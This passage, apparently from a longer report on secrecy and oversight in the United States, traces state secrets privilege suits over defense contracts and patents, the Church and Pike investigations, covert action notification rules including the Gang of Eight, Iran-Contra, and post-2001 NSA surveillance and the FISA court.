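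The Supreme Court's answer was fairer than the lower courts', but it depended on the payment schedule, since the companies would have kept more if the Navy had paid more in advance. Scalia suggested that contractors could negotiate the timing of payments with this risk in mind. The companies could have foreseen the risk because they knew the work was secret, and they had lawyers to negotiate the contract, a chance to protect themselves that the widows in *Reynolds* and the workers at Groom Lake did not have.

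Spiers's paper *General Dynamics Corporation v. United States* calls the decision an "unnecessary distortion" of the privilege. Elsea and Liu note that this was the first time the Supreme Court extended the *Totten* bar beyond espionage contracts. Scalia expected the ruling to matter less in future cases. It applies only if the contractor has enough unclassified evidence to make a plausible defense, and he thought companies hoping for the next defense contract would be reluctant to invent such a defense.

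### Secrecy orders on private inventions

The government can also restrict an invention before it is patented. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows defense agencies any application that might affect national security. If an agency concludes that publishing the invention would be harmful, the patent office must order the inventor to keep it secret and withhold the patent. The order can cover an invention the government did not pay for and has no share in. It lasts up to a year, but the agency can renew it repeatedly. An inventor who publishes anyway can lose the right to a patent and go to prison.

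The inventor may ask the agency that requested the order to pay for the damage the order caused and for any use the government made of the invention. If they cannot agree, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. The damage is hard to prove because the inventor has to show what a product would have earned from customers who were not allowed to hear about it.

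### Patent and software suits

A patent holder cannot use the patent to stop work that the government has authorized. Patently-O's *Patent Suit Over NASA's Mars Helicopter Blocked by Government Contractor Immunity* (2026) explains that the law moves such claims to the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the United States. There the inventor can sue only the government, not the contractor, and can win only a reasonable royalty. The inventor must show that the government or its contractor used the invention, but when the program is secret, the government may have classified the proof. Public evidence can still be enough to begin a suit. In a case described in *COFC Dismissal Order Highlights the Pre-Litigation Traps and Timeliness Bars*, a case note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, the plaintiff cited an article about scanners used by airport security and slides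 that named the Army and Air Force as a manufacturer's customers. The court held that this gave the government sufficient notice of the claim, even without exact model numbers.

In 1979 the inventor of a cryptographic device sought documents for a patent suit against the government. The director of the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes, swore that disclosing them would be a crime, but nobody made the formal claim that *Reynolds* requires. An appeals court blocked their disclosure anyway because it thought the formality would have made little difference, according to Elsea and Liu.

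Zoltek, a carbon fiber company, sued the government for patent infringement in 1996 over materials in aircraft including the F-22 fighter. The government claimed the state secrets privilege, and the trial court postponed deciding whether the F-22 infringed the patent. It first tried the patent's validity, which the parties could argue mostly from public documents. The court found the patent invalid. In 2016 an appeals court reversed that finding but approved the decision to try validity first, according to Justia's summary of *Zoltek Corp. v. United States* (2016).

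Trying validity first allowed the case to continue, but secrecy still affected it. A patent owner can rebut a claim that an invention was obvious by showing that others adopted it, but the most important users may be secret. In the U.S. Court of Federal Claims' *Zoltek Corporation v. USA* (2009), the judge let the government's request for an early ruling on obviousness stand over Zoltek's objection.

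A suit over software ended in 2026 without a trial. The software's owner accused the government of infringing a patent and copyrights on what Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege* calls "object-based identification software." In 2021, the government began claiming the state secrets privilege over intelligence capabilities, research, military systems, map data and the software's functions. The Court of Federal Claims tried for several years to keep the case going without the secrets. It finally decided that the government could not properly defend itself without them and that a trial would create an unacceptable risk of disclosure, according to Morgan Lewis' *From Critical Materials to Bid Protests, Contractors Face New Supply Chain* (August 2026).

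The court, subject and dates suggest that this was the suit Geospatial Technology Associates filed in March 2016 over a program called NINJA.pro. According to Crowell & Moring's *Contractor's Copyright Infringement Claims Raise Issues That "Must be Addressed at Trial"* (2024), the government argued that the company's president, William Basener, had written part of the code while working for an intelligence agency, which would bar the copyright claim. The company answered that he had written the essential part in July 2009, between two periods of government work. In May 2024, the judge found the facts too uncertain to decide without a trial and told the parties to prepare for one.

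The 2026 dismissal left both sides where they stood, much as in the A-12 case, but here only the government benefited. It did not have to pay for any use it had made of the software or prove any defense. Morgan Lewis advised contractors that the ruling did not materially change the law, so a company with a similar claim could also have it dismissed.

Secrecy can also interrupt disputes between private companies. According to Cooley's *See You in Court?* (2023), a company called GRID sued Quantum Leap Research and demanded details of its customers' contracts. Quantum Leap moved the case to federal court in July 2022, citing the *Totten* rule and the state secrets privilege. Only the government can claim the privilege, but a contractor can raise the subject early and hope the government steps in.

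### What decided these cases

The effect of secrecy depended on whether the government was making a claim or defending against one. When it sued *The Progressive*, it had to persuade a judge and file sworn evidence that the magazine's experts could dispute. When it tried to recover money from the A-12 companies, its claim failed because of secrecy. But when workers or inventors sued the government, they lost their cases because of secrecy, and the agency that had classified the evidence benefited from its absence. Murphy argued in *The Chamber of Secrets* that the government has come to use the privilege as "a sword and not merely as a shield." The phrase fits the software case, in which the government could not be made to pay because presenting its defense would have risked exposing secrets.

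The other main factor was whether the plaintiff had to prove something secret. Frost could not prove a violation without proving that waste existed. Zoltek could at least use public papers to argue about its patent. Kasza succeeded in part because she complained that the EPA had failed to perform an inspection, and anyone could tell whether one had taken place without knowing its findings. A plaintiff who challenges a missing procedure may therefore do better than one who challenges what a secret program does, although winning may only produce a report that the plaintiff cannot read.

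In the Groom Lake and A-12 cases, the courts did not find that the government had exaggerated the danger. The 1993 leaks suggest that the danger was sometimes real even when everyone followed careful rules. Scalia pointed out that claiming privilege could also reveal information. The government kept claiming it after clearing the companies' lawyers for the B-2 and the F-117A, which suggested that it had other stealth programs to hide.

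### The five questions

More people had access to secret information than in *Reynolds*. Judges read classified explanations, and the A-12 companies' cleared lawyers saw some of the underlying secrets. At Groom Lake, cleared Nevada officials received the inspection report. Congress learned of the presidential exemptions because the waste law required that it be told, but it had no similar source of information on the privilege. The Justice Department promised Congress periodic reports on privilege cases in its 2009 policy, but by about 2015 it had sent none since April 2011, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The policy also allowed officials to refer a complaint to an inspector general if secrecy prevented a trial, but the federation knew of no such referral.

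Only *The Progressive* case reached a judge before the event in dispute, because the magazine had sent its article to the government. In the other cases, the plaintiffs sued after the waste had burned, the Navy had canceled the contract, or the government had allegedly used the invention. Those suits took years, and the A-12 and Zoltek cases were still in court after two decades.

The judges had trouble with the technology. Warren considered appointing independent experts to advise him, but decided they would only add to the conflicting opinions he already had. The judge in the A-12 case was more willing to admit defeat. He thought both sides could argue persuasively about the government's knowledge of stealth, but that any ruling "would be a sham" with so many important facts hidden.

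Judges could stop a publication, dismiss a suit or refuse to move money, but they could not order a secret program to compensate someone if the proof was privileged. No court examined in private whether Frost's claims were true, but the Justice Department's environmental crimes lawyers investigated possible crimes at Groom Lake and told the Ninth Circuit that they had finished and closed the file.

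The public learned the most about the hydrogen bomb, the technology the government had tried hardest to keep secret. It learned what the A-12 had cost, but not whether the government had withheld knowledge that might have saved the program. The Groom Lake suits never established what the Air Force had burned. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Kasza v. Whitman*, Judge Pro eventually agreed to unseal the transcript of a hearing about an Air Force manual that the workers' lawyers had said was already public, but only after the government redacted the transcript.

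## The Church Committee and the intelligence committees it led to

Because judges seldom interfered with secret programs, most of the oversight fell to Congress. A few senior members oversaw the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which Congress created in 1947, but they met rarely and asked little. This arrangement ended after the press reported in December 1974 that the agency had spied on Americans. Senator Frank Church of Idaho and Representative Otis Pike of New York led investigations, and Congress then created the two permanent committees that still oversee American intelligence.

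### Oversight before 1975

The CIA's first overseers were small subcommittees of the Armed Services and Appropriations Committees. Snider, a former CIA inspector general, describes how they worked in *The Agency and the Hill* (2008). They met in secret, often at short notice, and usually made no transcript. They had nowhere to store classified papers, so members handed their notes back to the agency. The Senate Armed Services subcommittee had five members in 1951 and met once that year. The agency's directors saved the most sensitive subjects for private talks with the chairmen.

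In 1945 John Taber backed Albert Engel's demand for information about the atomic bomb project. Two years later, as chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, he complained to Secretary of State George Marshall that he had needed to deal with 26 people in Congress to get money for the CIA's predecessor. Marshall agreed that only a very few leaders should know about such funds in future.

The members of Congress who oversaw the CIA mostly shared its view of the Soviet threat, and they also had the whole defense budget to manage. Senator Richard Russell told colleagues in 1956 that if any agency had to be "taken on faith," it was the CIA. Walter Pforzheimer, who handled the agency's relations with Congress, recalled that "we couldn't get them to sit still and listen." The Congressional Research Service considers this early oversight more assertive than people generally think. That is hard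 to settle because the subcommittees kept few records, which also left them little evidence to defend themselves with in 1975.

### The disclosures of 1973 and 1974

In May 1973 the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, discovered that the agency had developed photographs from a politically motivated burglary. He demanded to know what else it had done that might be improper. The inspector general assembled 693 pages, later known as the "family jewels." They covered mail opening, surveillance of Americans, drug experiments on unwitting subjects, and dealings with organized crime over plans to kill the Cuban leader Fidel Castro.

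Schlesinger's successor, William Colby, told four senior overseers about the compilation before his confirmation hearing. Only Representative Lucien Nedzi asked to read it, and he took no action in his subcommittee. The other three, including Senator Stuart Symington, accepted Colby's assurance that the practices had ended.

Congress first responded to a different scandal, the CIA's effort to keep Salvador Allende from becoming president of Chile, which the press learned about from a congressman in 1974. That December, Congress passed the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, which required the president to personally approve every covert action, meaning an operation to influence events abroad while hiding the American role. For each one, the president had to make a formal "finding" that it was necessary and report it to six committees.

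On December 22, eight days before the amendment became law, the *New York Times* reported on the CIA's domestic spying. Snider writes that the oversight subcommittees had known nothing of these activities. That may be true of the subcommittees as a whole, but four of their leaders had known for more than a year.

### The Church and Pike investigations

The Senate voted 82 to 4 in January 1975 to create an investigating committee under Church, and appointed none of the leaders of the old CIA subcommittees. The House created its own committee in February and chose Nedzi to lead it. In June the *Times* reported that he had seen the family jewels and done nothing, and Pike replaced him in July.

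Church's committee needed internal documents and access to CIA staff, which Congress had rarely demanded. Colby decided to cooperate, telling colleagues that "you won't get away with stonewalling them." The two sides still fought over documents, and the committee, which had first asked for data on every covert action, settled for five programs and a general overview. Over 15 months it held 126 hearings, conducted more than 800 interviews and released 14 volumes.

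The committee concluded that the CIA had sometimes broken the law and violated Americans' rights. It also examined the National Security Agency's surveillance of citizens and the FBI's surveillance of Martin Luther King Jr. It found that the CIA had researched ways to kill or incapacitate foreign officials, including a poison dart gun, but found no evidence that anyone had used these devices. Between 1961 and 1975, the CIA ran more than 900 major covert projects and several thousand smaller ones. Three-quarters of them received no review from outside the agency.

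Pike asked whether intelligence was worth its cost and whether the agencies had predicted important events. To find out, he needed the raw intelligence behind their predictions, and he clashed repeatedly with the CIA and the White House over his demands for it. In January 1976 his staff gave the CIA one day to comment on a 338-page draft. The committee then approved the report for release without the security review it had promised.

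The House voted 246 to 124 to suppress Pike's report. The journalist Daniel Schorr obtained a version anyway, and the *Village Voice* printed it in February. The House Ethics Committee held 11 days of hearings on the leak but never identified the source. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee within about a month of Church's final report, but the House didn't create one until 1977.

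The Church and Pike investigations both found that the CIA had mostly done what presidents wanted. Church's committee rejected his own public description of the agency as a "rogue elephant," and Pike's report described it as "utterly responsive" to the president and his national security adviser. If so, a committee that watched only the CIA would miss operations that the White House ran itself.

### Two permanent committees

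The Senate created its Select Committee on Intelligence in May 1976 by 72 votes to 22. The House created its Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence in July 1977 by 227 to 171. Both would review the intelligence budget each year and authorize spending. The old subcommittees had relied on one or two aides with other duties. Within two years of being created, the Senate committee had a staff of 50 and the House committee had a staff of 20.

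The Senate designed its committee to limit partisanship. The majority party could hold only one more seat than the minority, a vice chairman from the minority presided when the chairman was away, and a single staff served both parties. The House divided its committee's seats in proportion to each party's size in the chamber, which meant nine Democrats and four Republicans at first, and each party hired its own staff. Some liberal Democrats voted against creating the House committee because they feared a return to secret oversight by an elite few.

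Both chambers reserved seats on their intelligence committees for members of other committees concerned with defense, foreign affairs, law and spending. They also limited service to eight years in the Senate and six in the House. This was meant to keep members from growing too close to the agencies, as critics thought members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had. But the limits also forced members out just as they had learned the subject, and Congress dropped them in 2004.

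The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 required intelligence agencies to keep the two committees "fully and currently informed," including about significant failures and plans. It also reduced the number of committees that were told about covert actions. Hughes-Ryan had named six, and the two new intelligence committees had brought the total to eight. A former Senate aide recalled that the earlier briefings were often cursory and allowed no follow-up. The act set no criminal penalty for withholding information.

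The Gang of Eight exception grew out of two CIA operations in Iran. In January 1980 the agency disguised a team as a film crew and got six American embassy workers out of Tehran. In April it supported a military attempt to rescue the remaining hostages, which failed. President Jimmy Carter told no committee about either operation until it was over. Senator Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested telling a smaller group next time, "so at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know." Congress adopted the idea later that year.

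### The mining of Nicaragua's harbors

The new rules soon failed over Nicaragua, where the Reagan administration was supporting the contras, rebels fighting the leftist Sandinista government. Congress had capped the CIA's spending on them at $24 million. Unsure whether Congress would approve more, the administration intensified its attacks in early 1984, and the CIA helped mine Nicaraguan harbors.

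On April 6 the *Wall Street Journal* reported the CIA's role in the mining, while the Senate was considering more money. Senator Barry Goldwater, a Republican who chaired the intelligence committee and usually supported the agency, wrote to its director, William Casey, that he was "pissed off." On April 10 the Senate condemned the mining by 84 votes to 12. Casey replied that he had mentioned it at two committee hearings and briefed one member separately. Most members thought he should have told them more about what was virtually an act of war.

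Casey eventually apologized and agreed to send a paper with each finding that described the planned activities and weighed their risks and benefits. He also agreed to report politically sensitive steps taken under an earlier finding. Casey does not seem to have been solely to blame, since a committee with a large professional staff had heard about the mining twice and not followed up. Snider relies heavily on CIA records, which are better evidence of what officials told Congress than of what members understood.

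### The Iran finding that Congress never saw

In August 1985 President Ronald Reagan approved an Israeli request to sell American-made antitank missiles to Iran, hoping to free hostages in the Middle East. The CIA helped transport a second shipment in November. When John McMahon, the agency's deputy director, learned of the flight, he insisted on a presidential finding. On December 5, Reagan signed one that approved the shipment after the fact and ordered officials not to tell the intelligence committees. A second finding, in January 1986, covered future sales and contained the same order.

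Oliver North, an officer on the White House's National Security Council staff, used profits from the arms sales to support the contras. A law had barred intelligence agencies from helping them since October 1984. In 1985 and 1986 both committees asked repeatedly whether the government was behind the weapons the contras were receiving, and officials said it was not. Congress found out about the arms sales in November 1986, when the Lebanese magazine *Al-Shiraa* reported them.

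Reagan had not used the Gang of Eight exception, which would have required him to tell congressional leaders in advance. Several CIA officers also knew something of North's support for the contras while they were briefing the committees on Central America. They tried to learn as little as possible, and a court later found that some had given Congress false or misleading answers. One officer compared his position to being caught in a "giant nutcracker." The committees relied on information from officials who took orders from the president, and in this case he had ordered them to keep quiet.

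North testified that he and Casey had planned to use the profits to fund a private organization for covert actions around the world. The organization would have needed no appropriation, so Congress would have lost its strongest power over it. Casey had died, and investigators found nothing to corroborate the claim.

Congress responded over several years. In 1989 it gave the CIA an inspector general who reported to the committees as well as to the director. It also wanted a 48-hour deadline for reporting covert actions. The Justice Department had argued in 1986 that the existing requirement to report "in a timely fashion" left the president "virtually unfettered discretion." Reagan and his successor, George H. W. Bush, opposed a fixed deadline.

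The two sides compromised in 1991. The law kept the vague phrase, but an accompanying report explained that it meant "within a few days" unless the president claimed a constitutional power to wait longer. The committees denied that this power existed. A 2009 memo from Harvard's Belfer Center said that Congress usually read the phrase to mean two days, but that presidents had sometimes waited longer.

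### How notification works now

The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the president to issue a finding before a covert action begins, determining that it supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The finding must be in writing, although in an emergency the president may decide first and write it up within 48 hours. It must list the agencies involved and specify whether outsiders will fund or carry out any significant part of the operation. It cannot authorize a violation of American law or, apart from the emergency provision, approve something that has already happened.

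The president must then report the finding in writing to both intelligence committees before the operation starts, and must also notify them in writing of any significant change. When deciding whether a change is significant, the president must consider factors such as the risk to life, the cost, and whether the change needs wider authority for research, development or operations.

If "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests" make it essential to limit access to a finding, the president may report it only to the Gang of Eight and any other congressional leaders the president chooses to include. The president must give them written reasons for the restriction and send each committee's chair a signed copy of the finding. The president must also tell the other committee members that the finding exists and give them a general description of it. Within 180 days, the president must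 open the finding to all committee members or give the eight a new written explanation for the restriction. The U.S. Code sets no limit on how often the president can renew the restriction.

A president who gives no advance notice at all must later inform both full committees, not just their leaders, and explain the delay.

These rules cover covert action, but much secret technology is used to collect intelligence. For the most sensitive collection programs, agencies often brief only the chair and ranking minority member of each committee, the "Gang of Four." The Congressional Research Service's *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications* (2013) found no basis for this practice in any statute or committee rule. Agencies justify it with a clause that makes their duty to inform Congress subject to "due regard" for protecting sources and methods. Committee leaders have generally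 accepted the practice. Bayh recalled that he and Goldwater kept some matters to themselves and shared others with the full committee.

The secretary of defense reports secret weapons and other military special access programs separately, through annual reports to the defense committees and notices 30 days before a new program starts. This gives the committees more warning than they get for covert action, which can legally start on the day they are notified. However, the president does not have to sign a finding for a new weapon, as the law requires for covert action.

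Congress has worried that the Defense Department too readily labels operations resembling covert action "traditional military activities," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2019). The label changes which committees hear about an operation and how soon.

### What a briefed member can do

Members can object to an operation, and their objections can change it, but the U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions* do not require the committees' approval. In 1988 the Senate committee voted 13 to 1 to ask Reagan to withdraw a finding on removing Manuel Noriega, Panama's military ruler, by force if necessary. The administration promised to warn Noriega if it learned that groups working with the CIA planned to kill him. Bush later abandoned the promise, and the committee did not insist on it. When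 Panamanian officers failed to overthrow Noriega in October 1989, Bush's national security adviser publicly blamed the committee for holding the administration back.

Congress can also withhold money. A classified annex to the annual intelligence authorization act sets the amounts for secret programs, so members can cut a program without naming it in public. Agencies may not spend money on an activity that Congress has refused to fund. Withholding money usually works slowly, because the CIA can start a covert action with a reserve fund that Congress has already filled. The committees have more leverage when the fund needs replenishing or the operation runs into another year.

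Members have used the same power to expand programs. In 1984 Representative Charles Wilson of Texas got $40 million added for Afghan rebels fighting Soviet troops, mostly for an antiaircraft gun. The CIA thought the gun was too hard to move and maintain in Afghanistan, but it took the money. In 1995 House Speaker Newt Gingrich put $18 million for covert action against Iran into the classified part of the authorization bill. The news leaked within weeks, and Iran's parliament set up a $20 million fund in response.

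Any member can propose a law to restrict or end an operation, and Congress passed such laws on aid to the contras. In 1986 Lee Hamilton, the chairman of the House committee, tried to stop aid to rebels in Angola until Congress had debated it in public. He argued that covert action should support a policy the public understood and should not change policy in secret. The House rejected his amendment by 229 votes to 186.

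A senator on the intelligence committee can also ask the committee to begin the Senate's procedure for disclosing secrets. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say on the floor, so it is hard to stop them from speaking out there, although each chamber can punish its own members.

A member who learns a secret in a leaders-only briefing can make little use of these powers. Critics quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2013) complained that such members cannot take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss the matter with committee colleagues. Silvestre Reyes, who chaired the House committee under President George W. Bush, said he could not bring a lawyer or a technical expert. A leader who wants to cut a program's funding must persuade colleagues who may know only its general description.

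### For and against telling only the leaders

Supporters of leaders-only notice argue that some operations put lives at risk and that each extra person who knows about them makes a leak more likely. The few who are told can still take their concerns directly to the president, and they are senior enough to be heard. Supporters can also point out that in 1980 Carter told nobody in Congress about the rescue missions, so briefing eight people might have been an improvement.

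That argument is convincing for a rescue that will be over in days but much weaker for a program that runs for years, because the president can keep renewing the restriction while the leaders become no better able to judge the program. In 1991 Congress said it meant the exception for operations of "extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life." Critics contend that administrations have overused the exception and sometimes gave the leaders no chance to approve or disapprove of a program. It is unclear whether presidents have followed the conditions, and the Congressional Research Service listed several basic questions about their compliance that it could not answer.

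The restriction also seems to rest more on custom than on law. The 1980 act's sponsors expected the eight leaders to decide when to inform the full committees and the committees to write procedures for doing so, but the committees' rules do not appear to contain any. The Congressional Research Service found that arguably no statute restricts what the leaders may share with their own committee members. In practice, leaders have mostly accepted the executive's conditions, perhaps because they fear losing access or being blamed for a leak.

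In 2009 the House committee tried to let the committees, rather than the president, decide whether to limit briefings. The White House threatened a veto, and Congress settled for the written reasons, the 180-day rule and the general description for other members.

### The five questions

The system was designed to inform the two full intelligence committees, which had 36 members between them when Snider wrote. But it lets the executive inform only eight members of Congress or, by custom, four.

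The committees should receive notice of a covert action before it begins. Over time they also received more written notices of other activities. After the CIA failed to report an allegation that one of its Guatemalan sources had been involved in an American's death, it set up a regular system in 1996 for deciding what to tell the committees. John Moseman, who had run the agency's congressional office, said the committees could no longer claim "they'd never been told about it." Written notices also protect the agency if the committees fail to act.

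The committees have time and professional staff, which the old subcommittees lacked. But Snider observed that members engage most with covert action because it calls for political judgment and does not require them to master volumes of technical data. The most detailed reporting rules therefore apply to the subject members find easiest, while a briefing on a complicated collection technology may go to only four members, without their experts. The committees have also limited outside help. When the Government Accountability Office asked for three intelligence assessments in 1984, the committees supported the CIA's position that the auditors had to go through them.

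Congress gave the intelligence committees ways to delay a program, change it or withhold money from it, but no power to veto it. These powers depend on officials telling the committees the truth, and several officials failed to do so in the Iran-Contra affair.

The design guarantees the public little information. The Church Committee's volumes came from a temporary investigation, a newspaper printed the Pike Committee's report against the House's wishes, and the press exposed both the harbor mining and the Iran sales. When Snider wrote his history, he did not seek the two permanent committees' records because they had been reluctant to open them to outsiders.

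## How the intelligence committees and the surveillance court performed after 2001

Congress created the intelligence committees so that someone outside the executive branch would know about secret programs while they were running. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA) began intercepting Americans' communications without court orders, and the CIA opened secret prisons. The commission that investigated the attacks called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*. The commission worried mainly that weak committees would leave the country less safe, but the programs that began after the attacks also raised the concern that the committees could not restrain the agencies.

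### The warrantless surveillance program

In October 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept calls and emails between the United States and other countries when the agency suspected one party of links to terrorism. The NSA also collected records of who had contacted whom, covering far more people. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally required an order from a special court for such interceptions, but Bush claimed the constitutional power to proceed without one.

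The White House decided which members of Congress would be told about the NSA surveillance program. It usually briefed only the heads of the intelligence committees, according to emptywheel (2008), a national security blog. The whole Gang of Eight first attended a briefing on March 10, 2004. James Comey, the acting attorney general, had refused to certify the program as legal, and officials wanted the group's support for continuing it anyway. The Lawrence Journal-World's *First congressional briefings on NSA surveillance given* reported, from a declassified list, that the administration had held 30 briefings for 31 members by May 2006.

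The law allowed the administration to notify only congressional leaders of covert actions, but this program collected intelligence. Senator Arlen Specter, who had once chaired the Senate intelligence committee, argued that the National Security Act required the administration to inform every member of both committees. Based on his time in the Gang of Eight, he also doubted that its members learned very much.

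Senator Jay Rockefeller of West Virginia became the Senate committee's senior Democrat in January 2003, but his staff said nobody briefed him on the program until July 17, according to UPI (2005). That day he wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand, explaining that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and that security rules kept him from consulting anyone who was. He therefore felt "unable to fully evaluate much less endorse these activities," as quoted in emptywheel's *Jay Rockefeller's Surveillance Machines* (2010). The program also reminded him of a data-mining project the Senate was about to stop funding. The journalist James Risen found no evidence that Cheney ever replied, according to a timeline by the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

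Rockefeller released his copy of the letter in December 2005, after the *New York Times* had revealed the program. Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, responded that senators had significant tools for influencing the executive and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools," according to *The Washington Times* (2005).

Roberts had a point, since Rockefeller could have pressed for a wider briefing or tried to block funding. But he needed allies to win a vote on either, and he could not tell most of his colleagues what the vote was about. Roberts himself pressed for a wider briefing only after the press had exposed the program. In May 2006 he insisted that the whole committee be briefed before its confirmation hearing for Michael Hayden, Bush's nominee to lead the CIA, according to a press release, *Senator Roberts Convinces White House*. The White House agreed. A senior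 Republican aide saw another advantage in briefing more members: "When they know about it, they are obligated to be quiet." Democracy Now!'s *Bush Admin To Brief Lawmakers on NSA* (2006) quotes the remark from the *Los Angeles Times*.

In 2008, Congress ordered five inspectors general to review President Bush's warrantless surveillance program. They interviewed more than 200 people, but former Attorney General John Ashcroft, former CIA director George Tenet and two other central figures refused to talk, according to Democracy Now!'s *Gov't Report* (2009). As summarized by the *Times* and reproduced by Nancy Pelosi's office in *IGs' Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009), the review found that the program had received too little legal review at the start and that its effectiveness was unclear. The Justice Department's inspector general released a fuller version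 of the report only after the *Times* sued under FOIA, according to DOJ OIG.

### How the surveillance court works

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has 11 federal trial judges, whom the chief justice selects for terms of up to seven years. A single judge usually handles an application, and normally only the government appears. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes the traditional procedure, in which the government identifies or describes a target, swears to the facts that make the target a foreign power or its agent, and proposes rules to limit what it keeps about Americans. The judge must find probable cause before approving the surveillance.

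The government can appeal to a three-judge court of review if a judge refuses a surveillance request, but the target of an approved request does not know about it and so cannot appeal. The court of review therefore had little to do. It issued only two major rulings in the system's first 30 years, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Intelligence court unseals wiretapping decision*.

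From 1979 through 2012, the surveillance court denied 11 of more than 33,900 applications, which critics cite as evidence that it was a rubber stamp. Reggie Walton, then the court's presiding judge, responded in 2013 that about a quarter of the applications over one three-month period had changed substantially after the court raised questions. The denial rate is therefore a poor measure of the court's independence, but outsiders cannot judge from Walton's figure whether the changes were the right ones.

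Congress extended the surveillance court's authority to physical searches in 1994 and to call-tracing devices and business records in 1998, according to the Federal Judicial Center. After 2001 the government began asking the court to approve whole programs as well as individual targets, so the judges had to rule on new questions of law and technology with nobody to argue the other side.

### Bulk telephone records

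In May 2006 the court secretly approved the bulk collection of telephone records. The government relied on Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which let the FBI demand business records relevant to an investigation. Telephone companies gave the NSA the numbers, times and lengths of nearly all their customers' calls, but not their content. The government argued that all the records were relevant because it needed the whole collection to find the few that mattered. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center called this "not a plausible interpretation of the law" in Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026). In August 2013 the court wrote its first opinion explaining why the statute allowed the program.

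The judges allowed analysts to search the records only for numbers that they reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism. But in January 2009, the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been checking new records every day against a list of about 17,800 numbers, of which fewer than 2,000 met that standard. Walton concluded that the safeguard had "never functioned effectively" and for several months required the government to seek the court's approval for searches. He acted firmly once he knew of the violations, but they had lasted more than two years, and he learned of them only because the government reported them.

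The Justice Department wrote classified summaries in 2009 and 2011 of how the government was using Section 215, for all members of Congress to read before they voted to renew it. The Senate intelligence committee made both available. The House intelligence committee held briefings but did not pass on the 2011 summary, so representatives first elected in 2010 could vote to renew the law without seeing any written account of its use.

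Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, a Democrat on the intelligence committee, had read the court's rulings but could not describe them publicly. In 2011 he warned in public that the government was interpreting the PATRIOT Act in secret. At an open hearing on March 12, 2013, he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all on millions or hundreds of millions of Americans." Clapper answered, "No, sir," then added, "not wittingly." Wyden had sent him the question a day earlier, and his staff afterward gave Clapper's office a chance to correct the answer, but the office did not do so. Other committee members also knew the answer was wrong, but correcting it in public would have disclosed classified information. Clapper later apologized for the answer, calling it "clearly erroneous."

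In June 2013 the *Guardian* published a court order requiring Verizon to hand over its customers' call records. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had given the newspaper the document. The order was part of a program that, according to the American Civil Liberties Union, covered all the major telephone companies and had existed in secret for nearly a decade.

Once the program was public, outsiders could test the government's claims about its value. The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, first credited the agency's surveillance with helping to disrupt 54 terrorist plots. By the end of July 2013, his deputy could give senators only one case in which the telephone records had been close to essential. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had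 made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. A majority of the board also thought the program lacked a valid legal basis, and in May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the statute did not authorize it.

### The 2015 reforms

In June 2015 Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection of telephone records. Under the act, telephone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed the surveillance court's approval to obtain those connected to a particular suspect.

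The act also created a panel of at least five outside advocates, called amici curiae, or friends of the court. A judge must appoint one when an application raises a new or significant legal question, unless the judge finds in writing that an appointment would be inappropriate. An advocate can explain why the government's reading of a law is wrong, or how a technology could expose more people than is apparent from the application. But the advocate does not represent the people under surveillance, depends on the judge for access to much of the evidence, and cannot appeal. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2018), the law professor Laura Donohue advised on a request for access to the court's opinions on bulk collection.

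Congress also told the executive to declassify the court's significant opinions as far as practicable. The government had long resisted this. It fought a lawsuit seeking the release of an 86-page opinion that had found some surveillance unconstitutional, according to Mother Jones' *Justice Department Fights Release of Secret Court Opinion Finding Unconstitutional Surveillance* (2013). In 2016 it was still withholding 25 to 30 significant opinions and orders from 2003 to 2013, according to a Brennan Center count reported by The Intercept (2016). The ACLU claimed a constitutional right to see such opinions, but the Supreme Court declined to hear its case in 2021. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissented and asked, "If these matters are not worthy of our time, what is?" (The Washington Times, 2021).

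### Clapper v. Amnesty International

To sue in federal court, a person must have standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) made standing very hard to establish for people who suspect they are under secret surveillance.

The case concerned Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008. It let the government collect communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups sued because they regularly spoke to the kinds of foreigners the government was likely to monitor. Some had begun flying overseas to meet their contacts in person.

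The Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiffs by 5 votes to 4, three months before the Snowden disclosures. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a future injury must be "certainly impending." The plaintiffs could only guess that the government would target their contacts, that it would use Section 702 rather than another method, that the surveillance court would approve, and that the collection would succeed and include their own conversations. Their travel costs did not give them standing, because people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that may never happen. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote in dissent that the interception was "as likely to take place as are most future events."

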